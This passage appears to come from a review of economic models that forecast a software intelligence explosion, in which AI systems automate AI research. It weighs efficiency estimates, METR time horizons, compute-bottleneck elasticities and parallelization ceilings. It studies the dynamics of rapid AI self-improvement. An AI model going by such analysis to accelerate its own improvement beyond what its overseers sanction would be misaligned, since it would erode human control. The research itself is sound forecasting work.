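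Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, although Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most software progress. Companies now spend billions of dollars on data. Through distillation, a model can also learn from the outputs of a stronger one with little compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capability with about 3 per cent of its training compute. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved over the year before its article although training compute grew little, and that better data explains this more easily than algorithms that need larger scale.

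### The straight-line defence

Cunningham and colleagues still use effective compute in their own calculation. They defend this by noting that capability, measured by an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of compute over many orders of magnitude. Each doubling of compute has therefore added about the same amount of capability. If algorithms affect capability only through effective compute, which is the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency, each doubling of efficiency must add that amount too.

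The straight line supports a constant effect of compute, but it provides little evidence about whether algorithms have the same effect. Suppose the gain from a new algorithm doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, roughly as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM does. Ten times the chips then give twenty times the effective compute, and a hundred times the chips give four hundred times. This is also a straight line on logarithmic axes, only steeper. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that their argument fails if progress depends on scale.

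The line is still useful for forecasting a few years in which compute keeps growing at its usual pace. Gains that depend on scale then continue as before, and it makes little difference whether the forecaster credits them to chips or to algorithms. Ho concludes in a summary of the 2024 work that algorithms contributed less to progress than compute did. That comparison is doubtful because some of the algorithmic gains would not have appeared without the compute.

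### Software progress on a fixed stock of chips

The distinction matters much more when compute stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model in which capability is min(A, T) × T rather than A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, to 1,000, adds nothing until T also grows.

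Growth in compute can also be mistaken for a series of algorithmic advances. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers that use the same algorithm but increasing amounts of compute. Their efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow when measured against slightly simpler Transformers. The growth measured against LSTMs would end as soon as compute stopped increasing.

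Forethought, using an earlier version of the paper, calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew historically. With compute held at 10^18 operations per training run, it would have doubled about every 13 months. Nearly all of that slower progress came from the one-time switch to Transformers.

A software intelligence explosion would have to happen on a fixed stock of chips, so a forecaster who uses historical efficiency growth will overestimate the strength of its feedback loop. If research effort triples every year, the implied return r is 0.83 when efficiency grows steadily by a factor of 2.5 a year, but 0.37 when it grows by a factor of 1.5.

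There are two good replies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected more compute. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers or AI systems doing their work would look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Forethought adds that a discovery may be worth more if it comes later. Had nobody tried the Transformer until 2023, switching to it would have raised efficiency several hundredfold at once, with no growth in compute. A large fixed stock of chips might therefore allow improvements that nobody could find or use today. Both replies depend on undiscovered algorithms, so they are reasons not to treat the small-scale rate as a forecast, but they don't justify extending the frontier rate to a world with fixed compute.

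### What the estimates measure

Published estimates of efficiency growth range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and much of the disagreement arises because they measure different things. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several of them, including an estimate of how fast the cost of running trained models falls, from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025). The highest comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

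| What needs less compute each year | Gain per year | Uncertainty range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 | *Algorithmic progress in language models* |
| The whole training process | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 | Whitfill and colleagues |
| The whole training process (best guess) | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | Epoch AI |
| Running a model at a fixed test score | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 | *The Price of Progress* |
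| Training a model to match an earlier one | 60-fold | 16 to 26 at some capability levels | MIRI |

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The pretraining estimate leaves out everything developers do afterwards to make the model follow instructions and reason through problems. It also assumes that all companies have equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. Ho, who also wrote Epoch AI's article, concedes there that the objection may be devastating.

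Epoch AI's tenfold figure includes the later stages, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement, because companies publish too little about the compute these stages use. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) instead puts many benchmarks on one scale. Tadepalli reports that on this scale software added 0.30 units of capability a year and compute added 0.27. Software progress was therefore worth about a sixfold increase in compute each year if compute grew fivefold, and less than a fivefold increase if compute grew fourfold. This calculation relies on the straight-line relationship between capability and compute, and the data behind such estimates are poor. The error bars on the pretraining estimates that Epoch AI collected run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

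To get the figure for running models, Gundlach and colleagues tracked the falling price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions with freely downloadable models, then removed the part of the decline due to cheaper hardware. Unadjusted prices fell much faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the test and the score.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this result with Epoch AI's estimate for training and a guess of about fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The three imply halving times of six to eight months. Their agreement is only partly reassuring, because a technique can reduce the compute needed to train a model without affecting the compute needed to run it, or the reverse. A forecaster who wants to know how many AI researchers a stock of chips can run needs the figure for running models. Tadepalli gives that figure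 half the weight in his estimate, and finds that efficiency growth is the largest source of uncertainty about an intelligence explosion.

MIRI's estimate measures catch-up progress, meaning how fast the least training compute used to reach a given level of capability has fallen. The 60-fold figure is an average across levels, weighted by the analyst's judgement. In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, the slopes at three of the levels correspond to gains of 16-fold to 26-fold. Developers who are catching up already know that the result is possible, and they can often train on the outputs of the model they want to match. The estimate is therefore useful for predicting how soon smaller companies will copy a new capability, but it could greatly overstate how fast the leading companies will reach capabilities that no model has yet.

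### Three years of effective compute

The choice of estimate has a large effect within a few years. The table shows how many times larger effective compute is after three years. Training compute has grown 4-fold to 5-fold a year since 2010, and the first row assumes 4.5-fold. The last row assumes that efficiency doubles half as often once compute stops growing, which is close to Forethought's comparison.

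| Assumption | Efficiency grows 3-fold a year | Efficiency grows 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing | 2,500 | 91,000 |
| Compute stops, efficiency growth continues | 27 | 1,000 |
| Compute stops, efficiency doubles half as often | 5 | 32 |

In Davidson's framework, if compute keeps growing, training runs would cross a 10,000-fold gap in effective compute between 20 per cent and full automation in 3.5 years at the lower rate of efficiency growth and 2.4 years at the higher rate. If compute stops growing but efficiency continues to improve at these rates, crossing the gap would take 8.4 and 4 years respectively. If efficiency also doubles half as often, it would take about 17 and 8 years.

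## Capability as a single number

Effective compute matters to a forecast only because of what it lets AI systems do, so every model needs a measure of capability. GATE and the Full Takeoff Model use the share of tasks that AI can perform, which nobody can observe directly. Forecasters who want data usually use METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index, both of which combine many different abilities into one number.

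### What the time horizon averages

METR's test suite contains about 230 tasks. The length of a task is the time skilled people typically take to complete it, or a researcher's estimate where METR has no usable timings. An AI system attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s),

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and s determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The system succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of length h × (1/4)^(1/s). With a 12-hour horizon, that length is 3 hours if s is 1 but only 1.2 hours if s is 0.6, so two systems with the same horizon can differ a lot in reliability.

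The curve also averages over all tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A few tasks can change the average considerably. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), excluding publicly available tasks lowers the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all the difference comes from a handful of research-engineering tasks that reward optimisation, which this model is unusually good at. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on these tasks. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its estimates,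 often a factor of two in either direction.

The same analysis shows that strictly better performance can produce a lower score. If every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task shorter than 15 minutes had succeeded, its estimated horizon would have been 9 hours instead of 12. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which extends it further into the long tasks.

Nearly all the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other work, including self-driving and using a computer. The trends were similar but the horizons differed, and METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

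### What the Epoch index averages

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who sat different papers. Each AI model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

Few models have been tested on every benchmark, but enough have been tested on several for Epoch AI to estimate all these values together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, uses the resulting scale to forecast capabilities and look for sudden accelerations in progress. The units are arbitrary. According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The *FAQ* also says that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field.

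A forum post, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares the index to IQ. The distance between two scores depends on the statistical model, so a rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same improvement as one from 140 to 150. The post also warns that the 2024 acceleration in both measures may come from a shared measurement flaw, because people choose benchmarks with current models in mind. If so, the agreement between the measures is weaker evidence that capability growth really accelerated.

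The arbitrary units matter less in a feedback loop because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, they cancel. If a modeller rescales capability so that the same improvement in algorithms adds twice as many units, each unit adds half as much to research, and the strength of the loop stays the same. Rescaling doesn't, however, fix a capability measure that averages over the wrong tasks.

### Many weak researchers and one strong one

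A model that represents research effort as a single quantity implies that enough weak researchers equal one excellent researcher. Tadepalli illustrates this with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The model predicts that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford. By the same logic, enough copies of a weak AI system can replace a much stronger one.

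Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, from progress in efficiency, its output per unit of compute on those tasks. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, had already distinguished the share of research tasks AI performs from its productivity at them. Tadepalli puts the distinction inside the feedback loop and holds human staff and physical compute fixed.

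In his model, research tasks are complements with an elasticity of substitution σ of 0.61, the value GATE uses. AI labour is the number of human researchers equivalent to the AI systems running on the available chips. The table shows total research effort as a multiple of what the human staff would produce alone.

| AI labour, relative to human staff | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
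|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 370 | 134,000 |

Improving efficiency alone means moving down a column. When AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research effort less than sixfold, because people still have to do the other half. Improving capability alone means moving along a row. In the top row, better capability adds nothing to research effort, because the same chips must cover more tasks and the total workforce has only doubled.

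Now let both depend on the level of technology S in the research equation. AI labour rises in proportion to S^η, and the share of tasks that only people can do falls in proportion to S^(−μ). Research effort can't outgrow AI labour for long. Nor can it outgrow the ceiling in the bottom row of the table, which rises as S^(μ/(1−σ)). Putting each limit into the research equation gives two conditions for a software intelligence explosion:

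efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1.

Like r, both count doublings, the first of AI labour and the second of the ceiling. In the long run, research effort follows whichever limit rises more slowly, so a surplus on one side can't make up for a shortfall on the other. Growth becomes explosive if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks fast enough, even though that share never reaches zero in this model.

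### Putting numbers on the two conditions

Tadepalli estimates the returns by dividing the growth rate of each kind of progress by the growth rate of research staff. Staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, a continuous rate of 0.86. His pooled estimate of efficiency growth is about 2.5-fold a year, a continuous rate of 0.92. Efficiency returns are therefore 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, barely above the threshold.

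Capability is harder to estimate, because no public list shows which AI research tasks AI can already do. Tadepalli uses the time horizon instead. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. The work left to people is then the share of all working hours that goes into tasks longer than the horizon. He also assumes that this share follows a Pareto tail, meaning that above some length it is proportional to length^(−k). He estimates k at 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon removes 60 per cent of the work left to people.

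The horizon has grown at a continuous rate of 1.93 a year since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that to software, since compute stays fixed in a software intelligence explosion. With 1−σ equal to 0.39, capability returns are

1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45.

(The rounded inputs give 3.47.) Doubling cumulative research would therefore raise the ceiling on research effort about 11-fold. Research effort itself would rise by less, because AI labour would only slightly more than double.

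All six inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations from ranges based on published estimates:

| Which conditions hold | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, and the data are noisy and describe past AI development. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing the other five inputs would remove 24 per cent. The remainder depends on how the inputs combine. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

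Tadepalli concludes that a regulator could rule out an explosion in the model by lowering efficiency returns by about 6 per cent. That figure follows from the central estimate of 1.07, but the 95 per cent range runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the reduction might be unnecessary or far too small. If research input includes the compute used for experiments, it grows at about 1.15 a year, and efficiency returns fall to 0.8 without any regulation.

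### Task length as the measure of difficulty

The estimate of k depends on very few tasks. Tadepalli starts with the 96 tasks in METR's suite that have measured human times, but only 15 are longer than four hours, and none is longer than 18.5. Fitting the tail above four hours gives a k of 1.31, compared with 0.73 above two hours and 0.52 above one hour. A true Pareto tail would give roughly the same value each time, so either the tail starts only at longer times or the distribution has some other shape.

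The longest tasks are also the most likely to be missing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks estimated at eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but only five of the 31 have measured times, and Tadepalli leaves out the rest. Removing long tasks makes the tail look thinner and raises k. METR built the suite to test AI systems, so its mix of task lengths may not match that of a research laboratory, where some projects take months.

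The capability condition still holds with k at 0.52 and everything else at its central value, where capability returns are 1.4. Returns fall below 1 only if σ is also below about 0.46. A thicker tail than any that Tadepalli considers could change the result, but the available tasks are too short to show whether one exists.

The assumption that only length makes a task difficult is harder to defend. If it held, AI systems would do about equally well on all tasks of the same length. But among tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on some and always failed on others, so something other than length made the failed tasks hard. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike some research decisions. A researcher may take ten minutes to choose the next experiment, but nobody can score the choice for weeks.

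Only the growth rate of the horizon enters the calculation, so its level could be wrong without affecting the result. If horizons on messy, hard-to-score work are a tenth as long but double just as fast, capability returns stay the same. METR found similar trends in other fields, which gives this defence some support. The defence fails if AI makes no progress on some tasks. If people always had to do 5 per cent of the work, the capability condition would eventually fail, although unlimited AI labour could first raise research effort about 2,200-fold.

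Tadepalli's split also leaves part of the Radford problem unsolved. Within a task, he treats quality and quantity as interchangeable, so an AI system that does a task very well is equivalent to one that does it adequately at a lower price. This assumption is reasonable for writing test code but doubtful for choosing a research direction, where many mediocre choices don't add up to a good one. Tadepalli acknowledges that his model leaves out an explosion driven by AI with better research judgement than any person.

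### Narrow and broad capabilities

A correct measure of what AI can do in research may still be a poor guide to what it can do elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capability, which feeds back into research, from broad capability, which raises economic output.

Faster algorithmic progress spreads to the economy only if better algorithms keep improving broad capability. Suppose the feedback loop is strong enough that each 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by 0.2 per cent, but the same improvement reduces the effect of further gains on broad capability by 0.3 per cent. The growth rate of broad capability then falls by about 0.1 per cent for each 1 per cent improvement, even as algorithmic progress speeds up.

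Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming, mathematics and the optimisation of algorithms. Many other jobs lack both easy checks and good training data. AI could therefore solve old mathematical puzzles while progressing slowly in less self-contained work. They add that a narrow acceleration might become broad if a system working only to raise its benchmark scores discovered an algorithm that learns from very few examples, which could quickly improve AI's performance in other areas.

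METR's suite contains mostly narrow tasks, so its time horizon is better suited to forecasting the research loop than GDP. The Epoch index covers a wider range of skills, but it can't show whether a rise came from narrow or broad ones. A forecaster who fits either measure to past economic growth assumes that narrow and broad capabilities will keep rising together.

### Growth spurts

AI research is similarly divided. In Cunningham and colleagues' training example, AI improves only one of two parts, and that part gradually needs so few resources that improving it further hardly matters. The loop therefore weakens, and the acceleration is temporary.

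Suppose, with invented numbers, that the improvable part initially accounts for 90 per cent of compute costs. Let the direct loop in that part have a strength of 0.6, and let the loop through AI capability have a strength equal to the part's share of costs. Overall progress then accelerates only while the share is above 70 per cent. The share falls to that level once the improvable part has become about four times more efficient, which cuts total costs by two thirds. The acceleration then ends unless AI starts improving the other part as well. Someone who measured the loop before then would have found a self-sustaining acceleration and, by extrapolating it, forecast an explosion.

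A spurt can also end because an algorithm reaches its limit. If the code that runs on a chip already uses half of the chip's potential, AI can at most double the code's efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains where results take few resources to check, such as in reducing the cost of running a finished model. Changes to a model's architecture take many resources to test and may come to limit overall progress.

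### Picking the low apples

The history of an algorithm can matter as much as its efficiency. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach any apple, slowly. AI agents pick faster but reach only the lower branches. If q is the share of apples within the agents' reach, then

apples remaining = q × e^(−human effort − agent effort) + (1−q) × e^(−human effort),

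where each kind of effort is spending multiplied by picking speed. Suppose half the apples are within reach and agents pick five times as fast for the same money. The table shows the share of apples picked.

| Money spent | On people only | On agents only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 46% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 2 | 86% | 50% |

The agents are ahead at first, but people overtake them when spending reaches about 0.66. That crossing point resembles a time horizon, since it is the amount of human work that agents can match for the same money. But running the agents for twice as long doesn't double the amount of human work they can match.

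Suppose half the apples are gone. If people picked them, half of the low apples remain, and agents can still pick another quarter of the original crop. If agents picked them, no low apples remain, so agents can pick no more. A model that records only the total number picked cannot distinguish these cases. The usual research equation has this limitation, and so does Tadepalli's version, in which one technology level determines both capability and efficiency.

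In this model, a new generation of agents brings a one-time jump in progress. Once the agents have found the improvements they can, human research continues at its old percentage rate. Progress accelerates by itself only if those improvements make the next generation capable enough to find an even larger number, which depends on how many improvements are just beyond the current agents' abilities.

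Cunningham and Shetty find some support in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records, four of which list help from AI. The AI contributions they describe were routine, such as replacing slow loops with faster library code, and saved about 1 per cent each. A new optimiser that people devised saved 21 per cent. In another case, the researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on a small training program he had tuned himself. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together made training 11 per cent faster.

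This evidence dates from early 2026, so it shows that agents' reach was limited then, but not where the limit is now. Even at the time, Cunningham and Shetty put the value of agents' work at about a week of professional effort in one passage and about a month in another. They also assume that AI doesn't make human researchers faster and that human discoveries don't create new low apples. Relaxing either assumption would make progress smoother and faster. Tadepalli adds that the model treats AI labour as abundant and so leaves out efficiency, where he expects the bottleneck.

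### Where one number is good enough

A single measure of capability works well while the abilities it combines improve at similar rates. Economists rely on the same condition to add up different machines. If every new model is somewhat better at programming, mathematics and judgement, any reasonable average will follow all three. The time horizon and the Epoch index are therefore useful for comparing successive general-purpose models, and for short forecasts that assume developers will keep training them in much the same way.

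One-number models are also better at predicting whether an explosion occurs than Tadepalli's criticism suggests. His efficiency returns are the r of those models, measured on the cost of running AI. They are the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of his draws, so the older models usually test the return that decides the outcome. In his simulations, 56 per cent of draws pass the efficiency test and 49 per cent pass both the efficiency and capability tests, so ignoring capability would overstate the share of explosions by only seven percentage points.

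The error in the predicted speed of progress can be much larger. If AI labour is 1,000 times the human staff and AI can do 90 per cent of tasks, a model that adds the two workforces together puts research effort at 1,001 times its old level, while Tadepalli's model puts it at 207 times. Both models may predict an acceleration, but the simpler one would predict the resulting advances too early.

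## Researchers, experiments and parallel work merged into research effort

Tadepalli's model separates what AI can do in research from how cheaply it does it, but leaves out the compute needed for experiments. AI researchers, like human ones, have to test their ideas by training models, which uses chips that could otherwise run more AI researchers. Most models merge people, AI systems and experiments into a single effort term, E, in the research equation.

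### Three inputs in one quantity

Modellers merge researchers, experiments and parallel work mainly because they lack data. They know roughly how fast algorithms improved while staff and experiment compute grew, but very little about what AI researchers add. If all three inputs feed a single quantity, research effort, then a return estimated from human research also applies to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of research effort by weighting each input's growth by its share of research spending.

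The weights are based on the assumption that a company divides its spending to get the most research for its money. If it could get more by moving a dollar from salaries to chips, it would move the dollar. Once no such gain remains, each input's elasticity equals its share of spending. If an input accounts for 30 per cent of spending, its elasticity is 0.3, so 1 per cent more of it raises research effort by about 0.3 per cent.

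Nobody outside the companies knows these shares. This hardly matters for staff and experiments, because both have roughly tripled each year, so any weighted average of the two has too. The weight matters more for the compute that runs AI researchers, which has grown much faster. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A 100-fold increase in this input adds about 5 per cent to research effort if its weight is 1 per cent, and 58 per cent if its weight is 10 per cent.

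Both calculations keep the weight constant, which is the Cobb-Douglas assumption that σ equals 1. When an input grows a hundredfold, the result depends heavily on whether that assumption is right.

### Estimating substitution from company budgets

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a shortage of experiment compute as one of the strongest objections to such an explosion. Beyond some point, adding AI researchers might not speed up progress without more chips for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace experiment compute.

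They replace E with a CES function of the two inputs, then suppose that AI can fully replace human researchers while the stock of chips stays fixed. If a is the weight on compute, the condition for an explosion depends on σ:

| σ between labour and experiment compute | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | (1−a)λ > β |
| Below 1 | β < 0 |

The first condition is the familiar r > 1. When σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, so progress accelerates indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find. If they did, a constant number of human researchers would be enough for an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

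The estimate of σ is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads companies to use 2 per cent more compute per employee, σ is 2.

The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, depends on whether compute is measured as the amount of computation or as the number of useful experiments it can run. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of computation halves, and a laboratory responds by using four times as much of it per researcher. Measured by computation, σ is 2. But suppose the leading models have also grown eightfold, and an experiment is useful only if it is nearly as large as they are. Each experiment then costs four times as much as before and each researcher gets half as many,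 so the same purchases give a σ of 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu estimated both versions, using 27 yearly observations:

| Data and method | σ if the input is raw compute | σ if the input is near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
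| Local wages used to isolate changes in relative prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

A negative σ is impossible in Whitfill and Wu's model, but their main estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They describe their alternative estimates as qualitatively similar to the main ones. That is fair for the experiments version, but in the raw-compute version, recalculating prices lowers σ from well above 1 to slightly below 1.

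The experiments version has a more serious data problem. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The choice of one third would not matter if the true fraction were constant, but assuming any constant fraction means that the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes in the data. The data therefore cannot show how companies respond when that number changes, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their estimate of the response could be badly wrong as a result. The equation fits the observations almost perfectly, but training compute appears on both sides of it.

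The raw-compute version uses better data, but accounting for the size of training runs moved the estimate of σ from 2.58 to about zero. If raw compute were the right input, that adjustment should not have changed the estimate. In both versions, headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and similar sources. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

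An experiment could provide better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, using AI labour in place of people to reduce the cost. An even cheaper option would be for companies to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### A hundred times the researchers

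The two main estimates lead to very different forecasts. The table shows research effort relative to its starting level when labour increases and experiment compute stays fixed. Labour and compute start with equal weights.

| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 | 3,200 | none |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 32 | 512 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

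If λ is 0.5, the pace of progress rises with the square root of research effort. A hundredfold increase in labour makes progress about six times faster when σ is 2.58, but only 4 per cent faster when σ is 0.1.

With σ at 0.9, Whitfill and Wu's condition rules out an explosion for any positive β. But research effort could still rise several hundredfold before nearing its limit, so progress could accelerate a great deal for a while. Knowing that σ is below 1 is therefore not enough to forecast the next few years. The limit also depends on the starting weights. With σ at 0.5, unlimited labour doubles research effort if the weights are equal, but raises it tenfold if experiments account for a tenth of research spending.

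### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

Researchers can save compute by testing ideas on small models and extrapolating the results. If a test using a thousandth of a leading model's compute were as informative as a full-scale test, a laboratory could run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu include this advantage in their model, but a constant advantage changes neither their estimate of σ nor the condition for an explosion. Small tests help sustain an explosion only if AI researchers keep getting better at learning from them, so that the same chips can run more and more useful experiments.

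Gundlach and colleagues found gains that vary with scale, which is evidence against relying on small-scale tests alone. A laboratory that ran only such tests would have undervalued the Transformer and might have overvalued data filtering. Tests at several sizes can show how a gain changes with scale, but estimating the gain for leading models still requires extrapolation.

Better researchers could also waste fewer experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI systems design experiments and interpret the results, two parts of what AI researchers call research taste. They did not test the third part, choosing which problems to work on. They wrote eight new research tasks and kept them secret, so no system could have seen the solutions in its training data. The system under test proposed experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same one every time, ran them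 on a single H100 for up to 40 hours of chip time.

The two researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent under the same limits. The best human attempt at each task became the standard. If that attempt needed 20 hours of chip time to reach a given score and the AI system needed 10, the system had a compute multiplier of 2.

The best system, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent range from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. Leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. These results are strong evidence that AI can now save experiment compute on tasks like these.

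The speed of the improvement is less certain. Final scores relative to the experts, regardless of the compute used, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. One possible reason is that scores rise more slowly late in a run, so a slightly better approach can reach the expert's score many hours earlier. The tasks also had quick feedback and easily checked results. Every experiment ran on one chip, so they don't show whether good judgement can replace the large experiments that the compute-bottleneck objection is about.

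### A ceiling on simultaneous work

Even with plenty of experiment compute, a large workforce may be hard to use. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and floor space can double its output, but two research teams that do the same work produce only one discovery, because a second copy of a design adds nothing. The λ in the research equation accounts for this duplication, and Davidson and Houlden's model of a software intelligence explosion also includes a parameter for diminishing returns to parallel labour. But as long as λ is above zero, the equation still implies that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast.

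*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory trying to double its productivity in ten minutes. Suppose that 100 engineers could do it in a year and that λ is 0.5. If the difficulty of the work stays constant, the research equation implies that about 280 billion engineers could do it in ten minutes. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that no number of engineers could, because they would need several rounds of finding, installing and testing improvements.

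He therefore caps effective research effort. It equals either the available research inputs or the amount that present tools can use at once, whichever is smaller. Only better "parallelization technology" raises the cap. One such technology is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project.

A ceiling affects forecasts differently from a low λ. The table compares the pace of progress under each, relative to today's, assuming a hypothetical ceiling of 100 times today's workforce.

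| Researchers relative to today | λ = 0.5, no ceiling | λ = 1, ceiling at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

With λ at 0.5, every hundredfold increase in researchers makes progress ten times faster, however many there already are. With the ceiling, extra researchers contribute fully until their number reaches it, and then add nothing. Even a perfect estimate of λ from data below the ceiling would not show where the ceiling is. Trammell thinks research was below the ceiling for most of history, when a shortage of researchers usually limited progress more than the difficulty of coordinating them did.

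The ceiling can rise as technology improves, and Trammell distinguishes three cases. They are easiest to see in the earlier example with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, in which each doubling of software doubles the AI workforce. If the ceiling is already limiting research, the outcome depends on how much each doubling of software raises it:

| Rise in the ceiling per doubling of software | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Outcome |
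|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 71% | The usual explosion |
| 1.6-fold | 88% | A slower explosion |
| 1.41-fold | 100% | Steady exponential growth |

If the ceiling rises 1.6-fold, infinitely many doublings take 8.6 times as long in total as the first, compared with 3.4 times in the usual explosion. In the steady case, automation can still raise the growth rate, but the rate then stays constant. If the ceiling did not rise, each doubling would take 41 per cent longer than the one before.

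An r above 1 is therefore still necessary for an explosion in Trammell's model, but no longer sufficient. A forecaster would also need to know how quickly the ceiling rises, and researchers have barely studied that.

### Waiting for results and working together

Trammell gives two reasons for the ceiling, and they may respond differently to automation. The first is that experiments take time. Each step of a training run uses the result of the step before, and researchers often need one experiment's result to design the next. If a project needs ten rounds of week-long experiments, it takes ten weeks even if a thousand experiments run side by side in each round. More chips allow more experiments per round, which might reduce the number of rounds, but the added chips don't make any one experiment finish sooner.

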